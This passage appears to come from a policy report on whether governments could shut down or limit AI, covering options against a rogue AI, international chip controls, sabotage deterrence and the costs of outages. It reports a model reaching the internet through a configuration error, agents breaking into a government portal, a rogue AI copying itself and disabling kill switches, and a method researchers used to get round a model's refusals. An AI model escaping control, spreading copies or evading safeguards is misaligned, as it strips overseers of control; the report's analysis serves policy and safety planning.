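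The domain name system looks easier to control because twelve organisations run its central servers. Nine have headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If these servers were shut down, most lookups would fail only after about a day, because many networks keep copies of the records. Domain names exist because people find them easier to remember than numbers, but software can use the numbers directly. Shutting down the servers might therefore do more to stop people from using the internet than to stop the AI.

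Physical disconnection would be more thorough but much harder. There are more than 1,000 internet exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. A few exchanges carry a disproportionate share of traffic, so closing them would cause serious disruption, but private links, satellites and connections within countries would remain. Vermeer concludes that disconnecting everything quickly enough to be useful would be physically impossible.

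People would lose financial systems, traffic control, public safety services, industrial controls and much else. Even a completely successful shutdown would only contain the AI. Teams would still have to find and remove every copy worldwide, and organise that effort without the internet.

#### AI against AI

The last option is to send specialised AI after the rogue system. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. The other kind, hunter/killer AI, would look for copies of the rogue system and remove them.

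The vermin and a hunter/killer AI would both need to break into computers and compete with a capable rogue AI. The vermin would have to change themselves as they spread, which would make their behavior harder to predict. Ideally, their designers would include a kill switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might discover it and use it first. A hunter/killer AI would have to remain under human control, and Vermeer suspects that the restrictions needed for this could make it too weak to win.

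AIs hunting a rogue AI would have an important advantage, because their operators could give them whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to gather computing capacity from many scattered devices. This gives the authority a reason to keep its own advanced AI running while it shuts down everyone else's, an exemption the anti-machinists in *Erewhon* would have recognised.

Vermeer rates specialised AI as more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, and less destructive, but highly speculative. If it failed, the authority could have two AI systems out of control instead of one.

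He suggests that the three options might be combined, with the specialised AI used first, internet restrictions next and a pulse only as a last resort. The specialised AI needs working computers and networks to reach its targets, so disabling the internet first would make the government's most precise weapon much less useful.

Vermeer's paper is a preliminary study, and its pessimistic conclusions depend partly on the assumption that the AI is very capable. He repeatedly rejects measures because such an AI could get around them. A less capable system might be unable to function without domain names, for example, but then a government would have less reason to shut down the internet. He also requires the United States to act alone, which excludes cooperation between countries. He thinks such cooperation could allow faster and more targeted responses if governments planned them before a crisis.

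### What a shutdown could achieve today

A shutdown is feasible now if a cooperative company hosts the system and controls every copy of the weights. Anthropic showed this in June when it suspended two models for all users. A company may still need days to find every copy of a model, as OpenAI did, but it can stop most of the model's activity much sooner.

If the company refuses, officials can turn to the data centre running the system. They have a reasonable chance of stopping it if they know where it is and can persuade the operator or a judge. This takes time, which may be acceptable when a model has a dangerous flaw that nobody is exploiting yet, but it would be too slow for an attack as quick as the one on Hugging Face. The agent in Brown's example works slowly enough for a court to intervene, provided somebody notices it and traces it to the right data centre.

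When a model's weights are public, an authority can stop a copy that is causing harm if it can find that copy. It has no practical way to withdraw the model from everyone who has downloaded it. No available measure is reliable against a highly capable system that has already spread around the world.

Preparation could improve the chances in the intermediate cases. Governments could find out who controls each data centre's servers and generators, agree on emergency contacts, and decide which court or official can order an operator to act. These steps require no new technology, but they would do little against a system that can move faster than people can trace it, which is why Vermeer emphasises prevention so strongly.

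Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management they would need to stop later. Christiano thinks that an out-of-control group of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as next year (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). People who consider that far-fetched still have a reason to prepare, because officials would struggle to stop even the moderately capable agent in Brown's example.

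## Whether a limit can hold when other countries do not comply

Even a perfectly enforced shutdown order applies only within the country that issues it. Developers elsewhere can continue, and what they build may reach that country. Opponents of national limits conclude that a country acting alone gives up the benefits of AI while still facing most of the danger.

### The argument against acting alone

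The argument depends on three premises. The first is that the danger crosses borders. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. An Australian ban on developing advanced AI would not have prevented such a break-in. The second is that the benefits go mainly to countries that keep AI, because their companies and armed forces then have tools that others lack. The third is that foreign governments and companies will not stop just because one country has.

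How much danger a halt in one country removes depends on the size of that country's AI industry and on how much of its work others take over. If the country accounts for a share *s* of the world's danger from AI, and developers elsewhere replace a fraction *d* of the halted work, the halt removes *s*(1 − *d*) of the danger. Hypothetically, if others replace half the work, a country that accounts for 4 percent of the danger removes 2 percent by halting, and one that accounts for 60 percent removes 30 percent. Replacement could be lower than expected if foreign developers had relied on the halted country's research.

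The argument is therefore much stronger for Britain than for the United States. American data centres hold most of the world's AI chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an August paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Supporters and opponents of a halt can agree that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, and that almost any lasting restraint needs international verification. Barnett accepts both points, although he works at MIRI, which favours an international halt.

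Noncompliance by other countries matters less when a system harms only people in the country where it is used. If a medical model gives patients the wrong doses, a country that bans it protects its own patients even if every other country keeps using it.

### Britain's refusal of a kill switch

The British government used a version of this argument in September 2026. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the state step in when a model malfunctions. He said ministers had no clear legal power to direct an emergency shutdown.

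On September 11 the Cabinet Office rejected a call for an AI "kill switch". It said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in the UK would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*, 2026). It also said that companies were responsible for the safety of their products. Officials said they were still considering narrower measures.

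The refusal makes a law less likely, but Parliament can still debate one. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, took the idea to the House of Commons, where members of several parties supported it, according to Arab48's Arabic-language report *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "زرّ إيقاف" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026).

Hale (2026) reported the government's refusal under a headline quoting Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher: *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. Kokotajlo was not defending the refusal and thinks it is better to have off switches than not, but he urged British politicians to concentrate on persuading the United States to adopt rules that would slow development.

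The government's statement is correct about models that companies develop or run abroad, but it is a poor answer to the emergency Clement-Jones described, in which an advanced autonomous model gets out of control. As Arab48 points out, a law like his could in theory shut down a model running in a British data centre.

### Stopping one dangerous system at home

Suppose the agent in the Brown University example rented its servers near London and was extorting money from British hospitals. Switching off those servers would stop the attack from that site, whatever other countries allowed. Britain would lose one service, and its AI industry would not fall behind. The foreign share of AI development and the chance of replacement don't matter much here, because the aim is to stop one system, not to slow a technology.

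Foreign non-compliance matters again if the agent has copied itself abroad or was running there from the start. British officials could then block some of its connections but could not order the operator to stop it. Critics of the British proposal also pointed out that victims took months to discover some AI attacks, by which time the attackers had largely finished. Like Thierer's point about speed, that objection would apply equally if every country had a kill switch.

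A government's power to shut down AI systems at home also protects people abroad. The Australian government could not order OpenAI to stop its servers in the United States, but American officials could have if they had known about the attack and had the legal power. Countries could agree to stop dangerous systems at each other's request, as police forces already do with criminal servers. This would require less trust than a halt, since no country would have to give up a lead in AI.

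### Constraining countries outside a coalition

The main reply to the argument is that a coalition does not need every country's consent to enforce a halt or a cap. If its members controlled the advanced chips, the factories that make them and the cloud companies that rent them out, they could restrict what outsiders build. Outsiders could still write software, but they would struggle to get enough compute to train a large model. The coalition could also offer access to chips as a reward for joining.

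The United States already uses some of these controls against China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department also acted against Chinese companies that rent better chips in other countries. It now requires a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exemption for US-based companies, according to a news report carried by HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

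This shows that control over hardware can reach well beyond a country's own territory, but not yet that it can enforce a limit. The United States aims to stay ahead, and Trump has suggested letting China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist. That would keep China a few years behind without setting an upper limit for anyone. A coalition that wanted to hold AI at a fixed level would have to accept the same level for itself, or outsiders would reasonably see the controls as an attempt to hold them back.

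Outsiders can also retaliate. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule. China had earlier suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Countries outside the limit can also make their own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, defending the controls, said that China has ordered few H200s because it wants to make its own chips, and that its manufacturers are probably many years behind. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that if the United States will not sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves."

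Without China, the coalition's limit would last only as long as the Chinese chip industry stayed behind. MIRI's draft agreement would include China, and few of the remaining countries could then train a frontier model without buying or renting the members' hardware.

Barnett thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than chips already sold, so timing matters too. He wants governments to control exports of chipmaking equipment, limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent instead, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centres. Trump announced in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, which would keep more of the world's compute where an American limit could apply.

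### Checking that members comply

Members of a coalition would also have to check on one another. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would do this inside monitored data centres. Barnett suggests that governments could use satellite images, studies of the electricity supply and records of chip sales to look for hidden chips outside those sites.

Proving that no chips are missing is harder. Smuggled chips may leave no records. A government that expected a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and its armed forces might refuse to admit foreign inspectors. Even an honest country would then struggle to convince its rivals that it had no hidden chips.

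If rivals did not trust the monitoring equipment, they could switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm that the machines had no power, but that would turn a halt into a shutdown.

Finished models are harder to verify than chips. Developers copy the weights across many chips during ordinary training, and a company could secretly keep a copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, so a country could destroy a dangerous model as promised and be unable to prove it.

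### What the nuclear treaties show

Nuclear arms treaties are the usual evidence that rivals can accept this kind of intrusive inspection. The START treaty of 1991 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to inspect each other's missile bases, although the two governments deeply distrusted each other.

Warheads are small and easy to hide, so the treaty's negotiators counted missiles and bombers instead and assigned a number of warheads to each type. Limiting compute addresses a similar problem in AI by counting chips instead of the models that people could train on them.

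The treaties are weaker evidence that a limit on AI would hold. They left each side with thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance. One hidden training run might produce the system that the agreement was meant to prevent, so inspectors would have to catch nearly every one. Unlike nuclear missiles, data centres also have paying customers, so their owners would lose money if inspectors slowed or stopped them.

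The treaties did not last either. The United States left a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. A halt meant to last decades would need to survive several changes of government in every major member.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang do not expect rivals to reach such an agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published. They argue that armed forces want exactly the abilities that would trigger a halt, and that a treaty without verification would be ineffective. They think fear of sabotage could restrain states instead.

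"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival will use the system to dominate everyone else, or will lose control of it. In either case, the government would prefer to damage the project before it succeeds. If every government expects its rivals to reason this way, none has much to gain from racing ahead.

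A state could escalate from spying to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then to open attacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally to bombing the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear to one another in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

This plan has no central authority. Powerful states would enforce limits on one another, and each could go only as far as its rivals would tolerate. A smaller country such as Britain would have little influence over those limits, because a British threat to sabotage American data centres would not be credible.

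*Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, contains the most damaging criticism. A nuclear attack during the Cold War would have been unmistakable, but progress towards superintelligence is gradual and mostly hidden, so governments may disagree about when a rival has gone too far or fail to notice at all. Nuclear retaliation would also have been devastating, whereas an attack on an AI project may only delay it, because the developer can restore the weights from a backup and rent other chips.

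The Hugging Face breach supports the point about visibility. OpenAI had its own records and still took nine days from the start of the attack to connect the attack to its tests. A foreign intelligence service would normally see much less. It could miss a real breakthrough, or react to a false alarm by attacking another country's infrastructure. Governments also have good reason to protect their own data centres, and better protection would leave them with less to fear from sabotage.

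Deterrence does not require certainty, though. A government might hold back if it thought an attack was only likely, and a year's delay could help a rival that needed time. The criticism weakens the hope that mutual threats would be stable more than it weakens the claim that states would make them.

The coalition plan could also require force. Barnett thinks an international limit would probably need credible deterrence, and that in extreme cases members might have to use military force to disrupt a violator's AI project. But coalition members would have agreed on a rule beforehand and would have inspectors to determine whether somebody had broken it.

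### How governments could lose the ability to limit AI

Governments that reject a limit today may want one later. Barnett lists 15 developments that could make a limit harder or impossible by then, sorts them into four groups, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Governments cannot track existing chips; governments cannot track new production | Operators defeat the monitoring of chips |
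| Training thresholds | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need much less training compute, or gain ability from longer inference | Developers can train one model across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | Somebody trains one; its weights get out; a model that can copy itself and survive without people gets out | | |
| Politics | | Society depends on AI; power spreads to more countries, or the United States and China go to war | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states will not punish violations |

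Barnett rates five developments as almost impossible to reverse, and all of them involve knowledge or software. People cannot forget a better algorithm on command, and nobody can be sure of retrieving every copy of a released file. He rates other countries' refusal to accept inspections as reversible. A government can change its mind, perhaps after an accident, but by then somebody may have trained and released a dangerous model. If he is right, most of the harm from non-compliance comes from what developers do in the meantime.

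The developments also make one another worse. Untracked chips are a bigger problem if developers can train a model across many small sites, and bigger still if better algorithms let them use fewer chips. A dangerous model that could do AI research would undermine limits that rely on watching human researchers.

Barnett admits that nobody can identify a clear point of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and before developers train a system, nobody knows what it will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early, because by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late.

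The same uncertainty limits his argument, since he cannot show that the opportunity will soon be gone. His ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Because his institute supports a halt, they are worth examining carefully, especially the claim that early action would cost relatively little.

However, he recommends measures more modest than a halt. He wants governments to track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, develop monitoring tools, make companies report what their systems can do, and share information with rivals. Governments could use many of these measures to enforce export controls or investigate an incident, even if they never imposed a limit. The burden would fall more heavily on small buyers, who might have to rent chips they would rather own, and on countries that want chip factories.

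### Talks between the United States and China

Barnett treats diplomacy between the United States and China as a priority because the two countries lead both AI development and world politics. An agreement between them could bring in their allies, while a war would make even basic talks nearly impossible and increase the pressure to build more powerful AI.

The American and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in May 2026 to resume the talks. In September they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two governments, except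 that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

The incident channel could help with the attribution problem that RAND's exercise exposed. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other. A quick call might provide that reassurance and help the host country identify which system to stop.

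The two governments still have to decide what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. Lieu's bill would create such a rule in the United States, but under its 15-day deadline, American officials might learn of a break-in two weeks after the Chinese victims did.

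Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. A day later Trump announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

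Bessent said both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the summit. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed on a narrower principle, that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

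Neither the US nor China has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Monitoring would be difficult even with goodwill, because inspectors cannot easily tell from outside whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it, whereas they can count the chips in a data centre. The principle also covers only how armed forces use AI, so it does not limit what either country may build.

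The talks have therefore produced a promise to set up a way to communicate and some shared language, but nothing close to a halt or a cap. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be near the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have a tariff truce to settle.

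## What is lost when capable AI is switched off

The argument against acting alone depends on the premise that a country gives up something valuable when it restricts AI. How much it gives up depends on whether the restriction stops systems already in use or only new ones, and on what people can use instead.

### Interruption, lost skill and delay

The most visible loss is the interruption of work that relied on the system. If a hospital uses a model to sort incoming scans by urgency and the model stops, staff immediately have to take over the sorting. The damage depends on how many people used the system, what they used it for, and how good the best alternative is.

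Returning the work to people is harder when skills have been lost. People who hand a task to a machine get less practice at it, new staff may never learn it, and managers stop updating the written procedure. This happens while the AI is in use, so the loss can grow for years before a shutdown reveals it.

Halting AI can also delay benefits that do not exist yet. Suppose better AI would lead to a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year. If a halt delayed the drug by two years, 20,000 people would die whom it could have saved. Under a permanent cap, another 10,000 would die every year until somebody found the drug another way. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients. Thierer describes one such loss in his drone comparison in Reason. Drones carry blood to remote villages in parts of Africa, and he blames regulation for the lack of a similar service in the United States.

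| Order | Interruption | Lost skill | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Partial: slower answers, or some users or functions cut off | Exposed only in the work that stops | Small, unless researchers needed the missing ability |
| Shutdown | Complete for that system | Fully exposed | Grows with the length of the shutdown |
| Halt | None | Not exposed, but may keep growing | The main loss |

A halt on new models seems to do little harm at first. But people keep building existing models into their work while it lasts, so shutting those models down later could do more harm than shutting them down early.

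### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026 was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no specific details of the security concern.

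According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had released both models on June 9, three days before the order. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Fable 5 came back on July 1.

At Anthropic's request, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, assessed the Amazon paper behind the order. In iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, she describes how the researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. When Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems, the researchers asked it to fix the code, then used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris thinks no developer could remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

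Users probably lost less than the scale of the suspension suggests, because few companies can have come to depend on a model in three days, and Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept running. Companies whose software switched automatically to Anthropic's newest model were most at risk. The National Law Review advised companies to find out which of their tools called the suspended models and what those tools would do instead. Suspending a model that had been on sale for a year would have disrupted users much more.

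The order may not have prevented much either. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but Moussouris and other security specialists also thought the abilities were widely available.

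A small part of the loss outlasted the order. After 19 days with no access to Fable 5, users got it back with a new filter trained by Anthropic. The filter blocks Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers the blocked requests.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates this to September 20, but NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives September 2.

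By September 25 OpenAI had announced that it was pausing other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with inference that involved tool use, in which a model acts through other software, for example by running code or searching the web. The pause therefore halted that training and evaluation but only throttled inference. Training and internal use resumed on October 1, at least six days after the pause began.

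The immediate loss was to OpenAI's own research, as it had been in August, when OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from stricter security. Neither The Straits Times nor NDTV mentions customers losing a product.

Outsiders can estimate only part of that cost. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The new safeguards also increase the compute needed for some parts of training by an average of about 20 percent, so with a fixed supply of chips, the company could do about 17 percent less of that work. Customers would probably get the next model somewhat later. Nobody can estimate the cost of a halt of several years from two pauses this short.

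### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Researchers and insurers have measured one failure of ordinary software much more thoroughly. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Those were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, and it took about ten days to get nearly all of them working again.

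Parametrix, which models outages for insurers, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. Health care companies accounted for about $1.9 billion. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) examined the internet-facing services of 2,232 American hospitals and detected disruption at 759, about a third. The disrupted services included some that staff use directly in treating patients. The study measured whether services were working, so its data cannot show how many patients were harmed.

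Airlines with similar exposure had very different losses. Most US airlines recovered within a few days, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put the cost at roughly $500 million, partly because its system for matching crews to flights could not catch up with the backlog.

An unannounced order against a widely used model could do the same kind of damage as the CrowdStrike outage. Many industries would lose the same tool at the same moment, and some would take much longer to recover than the shutdown lasted. But an hour without a model should usually do less damage than an hour of that outage. The faulty update disabled whole computers, whereas people who lose a model can still open their files and call colleagues. A company can also restore a hosted model centrally, without sending a technician to each customer.

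An AI shutdown could last much longer than the CrowdStrike outage, though. The June order stood for 18 days, and Buterin's emergency cut would last a year or two. CrowdStrike's customers could also return to a safe version, while an authority that stops a dangerous model may have nothing safe to restore. The $5.4 billion is therefore a poor estimate of the cost of an AI shutdown, and the comparison is more useful for planning.

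### Evidence on lost skill

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during examinations. The centres then used AI on some dates and not on others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

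The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). After it arrived, they did so in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4 percent). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If detection fell this much among doctors generally, they would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients in every 1,000.

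The study compared two periods, so a change in patients or working conditions could have lowered the rate, as well as or instead of lost skill. It covers 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, against 795 in the earlier one, and busier doctors may have been more tired. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, below the unaided rate before it arrived. Most randomised trials find that such software raises detection. If it did so here, something other than lost skill was probably lowering the rate in those months. The study also cannot show whether doctors recover once the AI is gone.

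A newer experiment, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), did assign people at random. It had 52 mostly junior software developers complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin did the work at Anthropic, which sells such assistants and had little commercial reason to want this result.

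The developers took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the experiment measured what people failed to learn rather than what they later forgot. Those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score better than those who only asked it for code. Employers may therefore be able to prevent some of the loss by changing how new staff use AI.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, although they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Someone taking over from an AI during an emergency would need much the same abilities.

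### When defenders lose their tools in a crisis

These losses matter more when a shutdown coincides with an attack. Attackers who rent a model from a company lose it too, but those who run stolen or public weights do not. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter in June asking the Trump administration to lift the controls. The signers included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). In SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, Edgard Capdevielle, head of the security company Nozomi Networks, likewise argues that policy binds defenders but not attackers.

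The signatories said the order took the best available tools from defenders, but they also said that GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet and Kimi had comparable abilities. If so, defenders could switch to those models, and the order did little harm as well as little good. The complaint is stronger for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic had given it, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted defenders. If Anthropic's description is accurate, those defenders had no equal substitute.

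AI can find weaknesses that people have missed. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real ones. A year later, during its September pause on its most capable models, OpenAI checked its repairs by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, The Straits Times reports. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a common data compression tool, that would let an attacker run code on other people's systems.

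However, finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until people install the fix. Brotli's developers corrected the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they released no new version at the time, so users of the released versions stayed exposed for months. An attacker needs only the flaw, while a defender has to wait for a release and then update every machine. In an attack that lasts three days, a model that finds more flaws may help less than one that reads logs quickly and shows where the intruder is.

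Much of the defensive value therefore comes before an attack. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* describes a limited period in which defenders can use AI to repair weaknesses that have built up for years, before AI-enabled attacks become far more common. OpenAI sells the tools it recommends, but if it is right about the timing, taking the best models from defenders for several months would do more damage now than after the repairs were finished. A halt to developing new models would be less harmful, since defenders could keep using existing ones, and attackers would get no better ones if the halt also applied to their suppliers.

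This dependence may grow, since OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. An authority that shut down every system of a kind would then also shut down the models used for defence. That might not matter if the dangerous system stopped too, but an escaped copy on hidden hardware would keep running and face fewer defenders. Vinge's Countermeasure left whole civilisations in a similar position, with no machines and no way to call for help.

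The evidence for epidemics is older and more mixed. In February 2020, researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used AI to search medical knowledge for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and suggested an arthritis medicine called baricitinib. RECOVERY, a large British trial, later found that it reduced deaths among hospital patients by about 13 percent. Identifying the drug took weeks, and the trials that showed it worked took far longer, so a brief AI shutdown would have threatened only the search.

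Other AI tools from the pandemic were much less useful. *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Using Machine Learning to Detect and Prognosticate for COVID-19* (Roberts et al., 2021) reviewed 62 studies of software that read chest scans and found none of the models fit for clinical use. Today's systems are far more capable, so neither example shows how much doctors would lose without them in the next epidemic. If someone had used AI to help make the pathogen, officials would want to restrict models with biological expertise just when vaccine researchers needed them.

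### Fallbacks and older models

Lieu's bill would have officials consider moving customers to a backup or an earlier version, but this works only if somebody has prepared one. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, executives at security companies recommend listing every important process that depends on a model, noting which supplier it uses, and planning a fallback for the most critical ones first. One executive expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they are more likely to depend on the same few models.

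Many organisations are badly prepared to stop even their own AI systems. In a 2026 Kiteworks survey cited by ITPro, 79 percent of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down a running AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells data security products, so it benefits from alarming results.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that a country that manages AI accidents cheaply could gain more from the technology over time than a rival that gets it first. This gives companies and governments a selfish reason to prepare. He is writing about harm that AI causes, but many of the same preparations would reduce the harm from a shutdown. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who found that accidents are hardest to control in tightly connected systems with little slack. For example, a pharmacy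 that relies on a model for hourly deliveries has no time to go back to ordering by hand, as it would with a week's stock.

A second supplier helps if the authority stops only one model, but that model's users would all switch at once. If the stopped model had handled 40 percent of demand, the other suppliers would need 67 percent more capacity to replace it completely. The developer could ease the shortage by running an older model on the chips left idle by the shutdown.

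Keeping an older model ready is cheap and worked in June, but it is unsafe when the older model has the same weakness. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could do everything in the Amazon report that had alarmed the government. If that behaviour had been dangerous, moving users to Opus 4.8 would not have removed the danger. Developers would need to test the fallback against each new threat before relying on it. A human fallback avoids this problem, but somebody has to pay staff to maintain skills they rarely use.

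### Exemptions for hospitals, utilities and defenders

How much risk an exemption adds depends on why the authority issued the order. If officials fear that criminals will misuse a model, leaving it on for hospitals adds little risk, because the danger comes from other users. The main weakness is that a criminal could steal a hospital's login. If officials fear losing control of the model itself, the same exemption could defeat the order, because a single running copy with internet access might be enough for the system to spread again.

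Utilities are a harder case because a sudden stop could interrupt electricity or water, but a model that operates such equipment is also in a position to do the most physical harm. The authority could limit the exemption to a copy that has no internet connection and can advise staff but not change any settings. Operators would still lose the automation. The remaining risks are that staff follow bad advice, or that someone steals the model's weights from a site with weaker security than the developer's.

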